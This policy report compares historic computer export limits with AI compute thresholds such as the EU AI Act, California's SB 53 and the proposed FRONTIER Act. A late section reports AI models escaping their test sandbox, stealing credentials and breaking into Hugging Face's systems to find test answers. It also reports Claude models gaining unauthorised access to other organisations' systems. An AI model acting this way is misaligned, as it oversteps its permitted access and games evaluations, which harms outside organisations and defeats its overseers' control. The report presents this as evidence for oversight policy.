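Despite the advice to review the limits every year, the administration left them unchanged between January 1996 and July 1999, then raised them in quick steps. The limit rose about 127-fold between 1994 and 2002, whereas doubling every 18 months would have raised it only about 39-fold.

The limit rose faster partly because officials began to base it on computers with more processors. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), they chose 28,000 MTOPS because they expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 to be widely available early the next year. They based the 2002 limit on computers with 32 processors.

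### The Power Mac G4

Congress slowed the revisions because it did not trust the administration to control sales. In 1997 several American companies had shipped fast computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and Chinese military users. A law passed that November required companies to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If the Commerce, Defense, State or Energy Department objected within ten days, the company had to apply for a licence. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days.

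President Clinton announced in July 1999 that he would raise the limit to 6,500 MTOPS. On 31 August, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for the general public. The 450 MHz model was rated at 2,775 MTOPS, according to TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?*. That was well below the new limit, but Congress had until 23 January 2000 to review the change. Hoydysh told the Senate that Apple could not sell the computer in more than 50 countries in the meantime, and that IBM had the same problem with its Aptiva home computers.

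The rule did not strictly ban those sales. For a civilian buyer in tier 3, Apple could have notified the Commerce Department and waited ten days. That is practical for a company that sells a few multimillion-dollar machines a year, but hardly for one that sells computers in shops. Apple turned the delay into an advertisement claiming that the US government had classified the G4 as a weapon, though TechJunkie points out that it was only a civilian product with possible military uses.

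Hoydysh complained that Congress allowed itself only 30 days to review the removal of an item from the Munitions List, which included tanks and missiles. In May 2000 the House of Representatives voted 415 to 8 to shorten the wait for computers to 60 days. The next increase, to 12,500 MTOPS, was due to take effect that August, but business computers with four of Intel's upcoming Itanium chips were expected to reach almost 24,000 MTOPS by the end of the year.

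However, the notices gave officials useful information. At the House Committee on Armed Services' 1999 hearing, *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports*, a GAO official said that companies had proposed 938 sales between February 1998 and March 1999. The departments required licence applications for 101 of them, mostly because the buyer might be involved in military or weapons work. They approved 16, refused six and returned 79 without a decision, which effectively blocked those 79 sales. Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group on nuclear arms control, told the committee that the system had "performed brilliantly" and that industry had shown no reason to change it. The G4 was a fairly good reason to change it, but Milhollin had identified a real drawback of raising the limit, since the government would no longer hear about sales below it.

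### Linking ordinary machines

The limit applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could avoid it by connecting many slower ones in a cluster. The DESCHALL volunteers did something similar in 1997 when they divided the search for a 56-bit key among thousands of ordinary computers.

GAO reported that by 2000 engineers had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. Connecting the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, and universities around the world taught the programming skills. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had built its own cluster. GAO concluded that the system of controls was "ineffective" because it could not stop countries from combining computers that needed no licence.

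But a cluster could not do everything that a single machine with the same rating could. Some tasks do not divide into separate parts, and others require processors to exchange data faster than a network allows. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters did not match stand-alone machines. In 2002 the State Department argued instead that clusters had made fast computers impossible to control. The disagreement partly reflects a weakness of MTOPS, which did not measure how well a cluster's computers worked together.

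Officials and outside experts considered other ways to set the limit. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer limits obsolete and suggested indexing them. GAO described two later versions of that idea. The government could tie the limit to the speed of mass-produced chips, or require a licence for any computer fast enough to appear on a public list of the world's 500 most powerful. Either would have updated the limit without waiting for a president to act. But a government official objected that sales figures had nothing to do with national security, and neither index would have stopped buyers from linking slower computers.

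### Justifying the numbers

The 1997 law required the president, when raising the limit, to explain whether foreign companies sold comparable computers, what military uses the computers no longer restricted could have, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO repeatedly found the explanations inadequate. The August 2000 justification covered only 22 of the 172 military uses that an earlier government-sponsored study had found running on computers up to the new limit. It did not assess how any of them would affect national security.

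The 2002 increase to 190,000 MTOPS also rested on a poor forecast. The president's report named ten companies that were expected to sell computers with 32 Itanium chips soon. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a machine. Officials had relied on information from the computer industry and had not formally studied what foreign companies sold. Demand also seemed small, since the Commerce Department had received only 16 licence applications in 2001 for computers rated at 85,000 MTOPS or more, and had approved 15.

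Defense officials told GAO that the new limit was based on the market and on what the administration believed it could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below the limit could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs. The limit was still partly defensible under the 1995 test, which also warns against trying to control what is already widely sold. But officials had looked mainly at the lower bound. They had not shown that important military uses remained above the limit, or that giving up control over those below it was acceptable.

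In 2000, GAO called the controls ineffective because buyers could build clusters. But in 2002 it criticised the president's report for not mentioning that the higher limit would let sensitive countries buy machines they had struggled to build. Both can be true, since a control that buyers can evade may still force them to accept slower and less reliable computing. Neither GAO report shows how much that disadvantage delayed any weapons programme.

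### A new measure

In February 2006 the president replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts trillions of floating-point operations per second and gives more weight to vector computers, which perform the same calculation on many numbers at once. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the administration wanted to separate specialised, made-to-order machines from ordinary commercial ones. Very different machines could have the same MTOPS rating, a fault that the new measure addressed and that raising the MTOPS limit could not fix.

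The threshold was no easier to justify under the new measure. Defense officials told GAO that they had not documented how they arrived at 0.75 weighted teraflops. Since 2002, the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for sensitive countries, with extensive conditions, and 28 of them would not have needed a licence under the new threshold. Clusters had also kept improving, and by November 2005 they made up 360 of the 500 computers on the public list.

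The Defense Department replied that military uses were too varied, and computers changed too quickly, for it to list every use and assess its effects. It also said that export controls could not prevent an adversary from doing military work on computers, and "can only limit access to the most efficient and reliable computers". Limiting access was a much smaller aim than keeping other countries from designing weapons. Officials could pursue it by following the market, and their revisions kept the limit above most ordinary products, apart from delays like Apple's. Keeping the limit tied to the danger would have required the analysis of military uses that the Defense Department called impractical.

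## Which AI rules use compute thresholds, and what does crossing one set off?

Most AI rules with a compute threshold set it at 10^25 or 10^26 training operations. A developer that crosses the threshold usually has to report to the authorities, test the model or publish documents about its risks. One American export control would have required a licence, but the government withdrew it two days before companies had to comply.

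### The 2023 executive order

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the government about their most powerful models. The order defined these models in two ways. The first definition was mostly verbal and covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts, that could perform tasks posing a serious risk to security. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares this definition with later attempts. The second definition was a compute threshold that applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Biological models are much smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed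 them.

A company above the threshold had to tell the government about any training it was planning or had begun. It also had to report how it protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model cause harm. It did not need permission to train or release anything. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

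When Biden signed the order, nobody had shown that models became dangerous at 10^26 operations, and no known model had used that much. Outside estimates put GPT-4, one of the largest models at the time, at about 2 × 10^25. OpenAI had released it that March. The American threshold was about five times that estimate, and the European Union's threshold of 10^25 was about half of it. The European Commission said in December 2023 that its threshold captured GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Heim and Koessler found that the computing used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, so the tenfold difference between the two thresholds represents only about 20 months of growth.

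### A licence for model weights

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, an export control that dealt mainly with chips. It also added the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations to the Commerce Control List. Companies would have needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security to send those weights to most countries, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and close allies.

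The rule exempted models whose developers published the weights. It also exempted unpublished models less powerful than the best published one, so the control would have covered fewer models as published ones improved. This was a kind of foreign availability test, which the 40-bit limit had lacked. Officials never had to apply the test, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

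### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue for using compute as a first filter partly because it is easy to estimate in advance and to check. They also argue that it tracks cost. A developer pays for every operation, so one that can afford to cross a high threshold can usually afford some paperwork, and small developers stay below it without having to ask for an exemption.

They also argue that a developer who evades the threshold by training with less compute, but with the same methods, generally gets a weaker and less dangerous model. The encryption limits had no such safeguard, since Fortify could strengthen an exported browser at almost no cost.

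The argument depends on the link between compute and ability. The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that better training methods weaken the link, but expect the change to be gradual. They also think Hooker overlooks how limited the threshold's role is. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer files a notice and runs some tests. This reply is weaker for a dangerous model below the threshold, because the threshold gives officials no reason to look at it.

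Heim and Koessler therefore oppose using compute alone to decide which safety measures a model ultimately needs. They would allow precautionary measures above a threshold if the developer could have them lifted once tests showed they were unnecessary. LawAI, a legal research institute, gave California similar advice. It called compute an excellent first filter and recommended combining it with exemptions, several levels of duties and tests of what models can do.

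### The European Union's 10^25

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. If training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

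The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after considering, for example, its test results and how many people use it. Officials can thus exclude models that the threshold wrongly catches and add ones it misses, but this brings back some of the case-by-case argument that a clear number is meant to avoid.

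Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. These duties are heavier than those in the American order, which mostly required developers to provide information. Developers don't need permission before release, but the Commission can later require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

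The Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The Act directs it to do so when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 did not change the 10^25 figure.

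The Commission's July 2025 guidelines add a much lower threshold. They treat 10^23 operations as a sign that a model able to generate text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. Developers of these models have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the definition reproduced by Counsel Stack, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model with the intent to exceed that threshold, so its duties can begin before the model exists.

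The law applies to frontier developers, which it identifies by compute. They must all publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

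From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes. Only the legislature can change the 10^26 threshold, even if the department finds it out of date.

New York and Illinois have followed California. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that an early federal draft largely shared the definitions in the recent state measures, including the 10^26 threshold. Some duties differ by state. New York, for example, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

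### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, want a single federal law to replace much of this. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 and that the House sent it to two committees. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's 10^26 threshold and adds three levels of duty based on the developer's size.

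Under the bill, a company of any size that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report when it released the model, and would have to report critical safety incidents. A developer that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years would also have to register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an annual independent audit. At the top level, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge continually whether it was controlling catastrophic risks well enough. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

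The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. A developer that broke an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. Crossing the 10^26 threshold would not by itself trigger an order, but the Secretary could not use this power on a model below it, even a dangerous one.

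A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the compute and money thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for keeping or changing them. A more serious weakness of this revision clause is that the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but never lower them, even though the bill also calls for the level that best separates dangerous models from harmless ones, taking better algorithms into account.

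Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, as Heim and Koessler explain, because they let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. A regulator might raise one if models just above it turn out to be harmless, or if training becomes so cheap that the rule starts to cover many small developers. The bill lets the regulator raise its threshold but not lower it. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations proved dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. States could not easily cover such a model themselves, because the bill would stop them from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers in this field.

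Under the FRONTIER Act, a higher threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the government published it. Congress once gave itself 180 days to review higher limits on computer exports, and the wait held up sales of Apple's Power Mac G4. A delay under the FRONTIER Act would do less damage, because a developer waiting for the higher threshold would have to keep filing reports but could still sell its model.

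### Counting the operations

The Commission's guidelines let developers count in two ways. They can start from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed the chips actually reach. Or they can start from the model. For the most common design, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes in training. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. It has 405 billion parameters, so the formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the European threshold but well below the American one.

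The guidelines accept compute estimates accurate to within 30 percent. Heim and Koessler consider the exact estimation method unimportant because the compute used in the largest training runs grows so quickly. If it grows fourfold a year, a 30 percent error equals just over two months of growth.

The rules differ more over which work to count. The preamble to the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by another model). California's law and the FRONTIER Act count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major modification, but do not mention synthetic data. A developer that used 9 × 10^24 operations for training and another 2 × 10^24 to generate the training text would cross the European threshold, though neither amount would do so alone. The American definitions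 count both integer and floating-point operations, while the European one counts only floating-point operations, so a developer that trained partly with integers could have a lower total in Europe.

Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in the main training run, and they point out that the research linking compute to performance measured nothing else. Later stages usually added very little to the total, though they knew of one case where the addition was 14 percent. But they also cite estimates that these stages can improve a model's abilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Even counting the later stages therefore captured very little of the ability they added.

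Compute thresholds are harder to apply when one company modifies another's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the second company takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires. California's threshold is based on how much compute the company itself has used or intends to use, so it too appears to leave out a company that makes small changes to a very large model. The FRONTIER Act is less clear, because it adds the compute for the original training run to that for later modifications without specifying that the same company must have done both.

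### The dispute over 10^25

When the AI developer Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that the law might miss some powerful models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a federal law with a threshold one-tenth as high. It would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These developers would have to publish test results and regular risk reports, have an independent evaluator review them, and protect their models from theft. The government could also block a dangerous release.

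Anthropic then gave a few congressional offices a draft bill, which *Politico* published on 16 October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. As in the FRONTIER Act, crossing the threshold would lead to testing and publication, but blocking a model would require a separate decision about its danger.

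David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked the draft as too broad. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, he argued that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so the rules might protect the established companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) put the proposed threshold at about a hundredth of the compute associated with leading models.

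A training run of 10^25 operations no longer requires a giant company. If A100 chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed and cost $2 an hour each to rent, the run would cost about $45 million, which a well-funded start-up can raise. Newer chips could do it for less.

But a start-up that spent $45 million on training would be far below both money thresholds in Anthropic's framework. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* likewise described the combined test as capturing only a small number. With the size test, lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would mainly bring in more models from large companies. Sacks's objection applies better to the EU AI Act, which applies its 10^25 threshold to developers of any size.

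The size test is also the closest thing to a reply from Anthropic to Sacks's criticism, although it came four months earlier. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, described the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Cimino's response to critics, which covered state laws, the blocking of models, risk thresholds and updates. The risk threshold he discussed was the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic. He said Anthropic had copied it from California law, which can't be true of the compute threshold, since California's is 10^26.

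Sacks's "eventually" is still partly justified, because a growing company could spend more than $1 billion on research before it had much revenue, and Anthropic's framework would then cover it. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties apply only to companies with both high spending and at least $50 million in revenue. But its lightest duties apply to companies of any size, so a start-up that trained a model above 10^26 would have to publish and report under that bill, even though it might have no duties under Anthropic's framework.

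### The rules compared

| Rule | Training operations | What counts | What crossing sets off | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | Over 10^26; over 10^23 for biological data | Integer or floating-point operations | Notify the government; report security measures and test results | Commerce Department writes and updates its own definition |
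| US AI diffusion rule (January 2025, rescinded that May) | 10^26 or more | Operations used in training | Licence to export unpublished weights to most countries | Exempts models less powerful than the best published one |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Over 10^25 | Floating-point operations, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; reduce risks; report incidents; secure the model | Commission can raise or lower it |
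| California SB 53 (in force; New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws) | Over 10^26 | Integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents; safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | California agency advises yearly; legislature decides |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed July 2026) | Over 10^26 | Same as California | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents; audits and outside verification for larger developers | Under Secretary can only raise it; review at least every two years |
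| Anthropic's framework (proposed June 2026) | Over 10^25, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Floating-point operations used in training | Publish tests and risk reports; independent review; security programme | Under the draft bill, only Congress can make the rules stricter |

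## Are AI compute thresholds going out of date in the same way?

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. As training runs grow, more models cross it, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Better training methods also let developers build strong models without crossing it. Goodman and colleagues described much the same problem with computer export controls in 1995. Direct evidence of it in AI came in December 2026, when a co-founder of Anthropic disclosed that most of the models the company had released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law.

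### More models above the threshold

The fourfold yearly growth in the computing used to train leading models is part of a long trend. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the amount used rose by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Smaller developers reach the same thresholds later. If everyone's training runs grow fourfold a year, a developer whose runs are a tenth the size of the leader's reaches any given threshold 20 months after the leader, and one whose runs are a hundredth the size reaches it after about three years and four months.

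Leading AI developers have meanwhile moved far past the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Three years of growth at the same rate from GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 operations in March 2023 gives about 1.3 × 10^27. *my picture of the present in ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud at about 10^27, based on electricity supply. A supply of 300 megawatts can run about 200,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which would perform 1.3 × 10^27 operations in three months at 40 percent of their top speed. This is how much computing the companies could have used, and they may have used less.

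If the estimate is about right, the largest training runs use a hundred times as much compute as the European threshold, and a rule written for a handful of leading models now also covers models from developers well behind the leaders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

The 56-bit encryption limit is already out of date, but most exporters who exceed it now face little or no paperwork. The European duties for models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations are much heavier, so covering too many models imposes a greater burden.

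### Strong models below the threshold

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Peter Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development and would rely on compute thresholds to do so. Better training methods undermine both of the conditions he gives for thresholds to work: advanced models must need large clusters of chips that a government can monitor, and models below the threshold must stay harmless.

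If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log r years. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 2.1 years if r is 3, or in about 7 months if r is 60. The table continues the calculation.

| Time from now | Operations needed, at 3 times a year | Operations needed, at 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 10^26 |
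| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The last figure, a 60-fold improvement each year, is hard to believe. President Biden's executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations a little over three years ago. If methods had improved 60-fold every year since, 4.6 × 10^20 operations would now be enough to match what 10^26 could achieve in 2023. A single A100 chip at full speed performs that many in under three weeks, and nobody has shown anything close to such a result. A 60-fold rate might describe one good year or certain abilities, but it can't have held for all abilities over three years.

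Even the lowest estimate is enough to cause problems for a fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a model as capable as GPT-4 would have needed fewer than 10^25 operations by the end of 2023, before the European Union had adopted its AI Act.

The estimates differ widely partly because an improvement can save a larger share of compute in a large training run than in a small one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new model design saves almost no compute at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Researchers who measured only small runs would then underestimate progress near the legal thresholds. For the same reason, it is risky to apply a rate measured in large runs to tiny ones, as the last row of the table does.

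The answer also depends on how researchers measure ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that since early 2026 OpenAI's models had been improving 4 to 10 times faster than before at predicting text. Their improvement on a broad index of benchmarks did not speed up as much, according to a Chinese technology report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An estimate based on text prediction could therefore give a faster rate than one based on what the models can do.

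Encryption limits went out of date more slowly than AI compute thresholds do. Under the 18-month doubling rule, a tenfold margin lasts five years. For an AI threshold, it lasts 2.1 years even at the lowest estimate of growth. Lawmakers have also left smaller margins for AI. The step from 40 to 56 bits multiplied an attacker's work by 65,536, while the European and American compute thresholds are only a factor of ten apart.

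Correcting one kind of erosion means raising the threshold so that it singles out the few leading models, while correcting the other means lowering it so that it keeps catching models with a dangerous ability. Erben and colleagues would raise the European threshold to the American level, and Anthropic would lower the American threshold to the European level. Both proposals can be reasonable because they respond to different failures. But no single number can correct for both, so lawmakers have to decide which models the rule is for before raising or lowering the threshold.

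### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated how much computing went into Claude, the company's family of models. He said that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, some with considerably fewer, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. Laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish accepted that publishing them would do Anthropic some harm but thought the matter had become too important to keep quiet.

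The totals include reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). So Anthropic did not get below 10^26 by leaving those stages out of the count.

On the same day, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a longer argument, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It gives the company's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). OpenAI's chief scientist had published the equivalent figures in November and suggested that laboratories use them to set common limits. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that most of the growth in ability now came from better methods, so total training compute was a much poorer guide to a model's ability than its loss. He thought a developer might be able to stay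 at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research.

Kaplan still called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need vast amounts for experiments and for producing synthetic data. Much of that work lies outside the training run that American thresholds cover. A developer can use a lot of computing to find a better method, then apply it in a training run that stays below the threshold.

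Anthropic did not say which models fell below 10^26, how far below they fell, or which of them it thought had advanced the frontier. McCandlish's statement also covers only released models. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scores 186.3 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

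Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" does not rule out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. Nesov guessed that several versions of Opus, a smaller Claude model, fell below that threshold, and that Anthropic's next very large model would use around 1.5 × 10^27. On this reading, the threshold would miss models that led the field in some respect when they came out, but would perhaps still cover the most capable model at any given time.

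Nesov's second point is that safety depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need, which we can't learn from the average Claude model. If the first Fable model took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. But the starting figure and the efficiency gain are both guesses, and the margin would be thin even if they were correct. After one more year at the lowest rate Barnett cites, the same ability would take about 3 × 10^25.

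Numerical precision also complicates such comparisons, because chips perform operations faster when the numbers are less precise. Older chips manage about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, and by Nesov's account NVIDIA's new Rubin chips manage 4.4 times as many. The American definitions do not distinguish between 8-bit and 16-bit operations, so a developer using 8-bit numbers could reach twice the total, or more, of one using 16-bit numbers on identical chips for the same time. MTOPS, the old measure for computer exports, did adjust for the length of the numbers.

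Anthropic has an interest in this debate, since it has been asking for a 10^25 threshold since June and the disclosure supports its case. But McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes its training is more efficient than theirs. A company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to publish evidence that the present threshold doesn't cover its own models and then ask for one that would.

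### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, describes the break-in. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the software between their test environment and the internet, got out, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They obtained login credentials, took over outside computers and entered part of Hugging Face's own systems. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations'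 systems.

OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July, but SB 53, California's frontier AI law, did not require it to. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. An AI model breaking into another company's servers is the kind of evidence lawmakers wanted, but they had to rely on OpenAI to volunteer it.

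Accounts differ on why the law did not apply. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on a compute threshold of 10^26 operations alone had left the incident outside regulation. That would be true if both OpenAI models had used fewer operations than that. But McCandlish also said that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures, so he was presumably relying on an estimate.

The harm definition offers a simpler explanation. According to the California Assembly paper's summary of the law, developers must report incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The models were looking for test answers, and none of these accounts describes harm on that scale. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That phrase could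 refer to the compute threshold, but it fits the harm test better.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, pointed to another gap in August when it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The stage of development can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two models was already public, although OpenAI was running it in an internal test.

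The harm definition therefore probably excluded the incident by itself, so lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would probably not have been enough to cover it. If the models did fall below 10^26, California would have needed both a lower threshold and a broader harm definition. The intrusion is good evidence that SB 53 can miss a serious event, but weak evidence that the compute threshold was the reason.

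California's proposals focus more on reporting and testing than on compute. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced a state report in November that recommends wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends baseline standards for all AI companies. None of the main recommendations in the announcement is a new compute threshold.

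The legislature had narrowed the bill in 2025 to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. It excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation. The law's findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), state that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary. The findings anticipate weaker developers catching up, but not a leading developer's newest models falling below the threshold.

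Encryption exporters faced only one test, which was key length. Products with longer keys generally needed a licence whether or not anyone had misused them, so officials learned of these products before they were sold. SB 53's duty to report incidents applies only above a compute threshold and only when the harm reaches a high level, so an event that fails either test can go unreported.

### Ability without counted compute

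A training threshold also misses ability that comes from other sources, such as the computing a model does when it is used, which engineers call inference. Many current models can work on a problem at length before answering, and they tend to do better when they work for longer. The extra computing doesn't count toward the training total, so a regulator looking at that total would see no difference between a model that answers in a second and the same model working for a week.

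Barnett regards this as a possible reason to monitor inference too, but adds that if dangerous results take a very large amount of computing at the time of use, only the owners of large clusters can get them, and a government might already be watching those clusters. This no longer holds once a model is good enough to produce dangerous results without running for long. Training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it.

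The 1992 encryption agreement dealt with a version of this problem by barring companies from applying both approved ciphers to the same data. The compute thresholds in force do not similarly limit how long someone may run a model.

Distillation is another source. A developer trains a smaller model on text produced by a large one, so that the smaller model picks up some of the larger one's ability. A threshold may count little of the compute behind that ability. Suppose a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3.1, writes a trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter for each token, that takes about 8 × 10^23 operations. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the text, at six operations per parameter for each token, takes another 4 × 10^23. The total is about an eighth of the European threshold, although the large model took about 3.8 × 10^25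 operations to train. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so the count there might include only the training of the smaller model.

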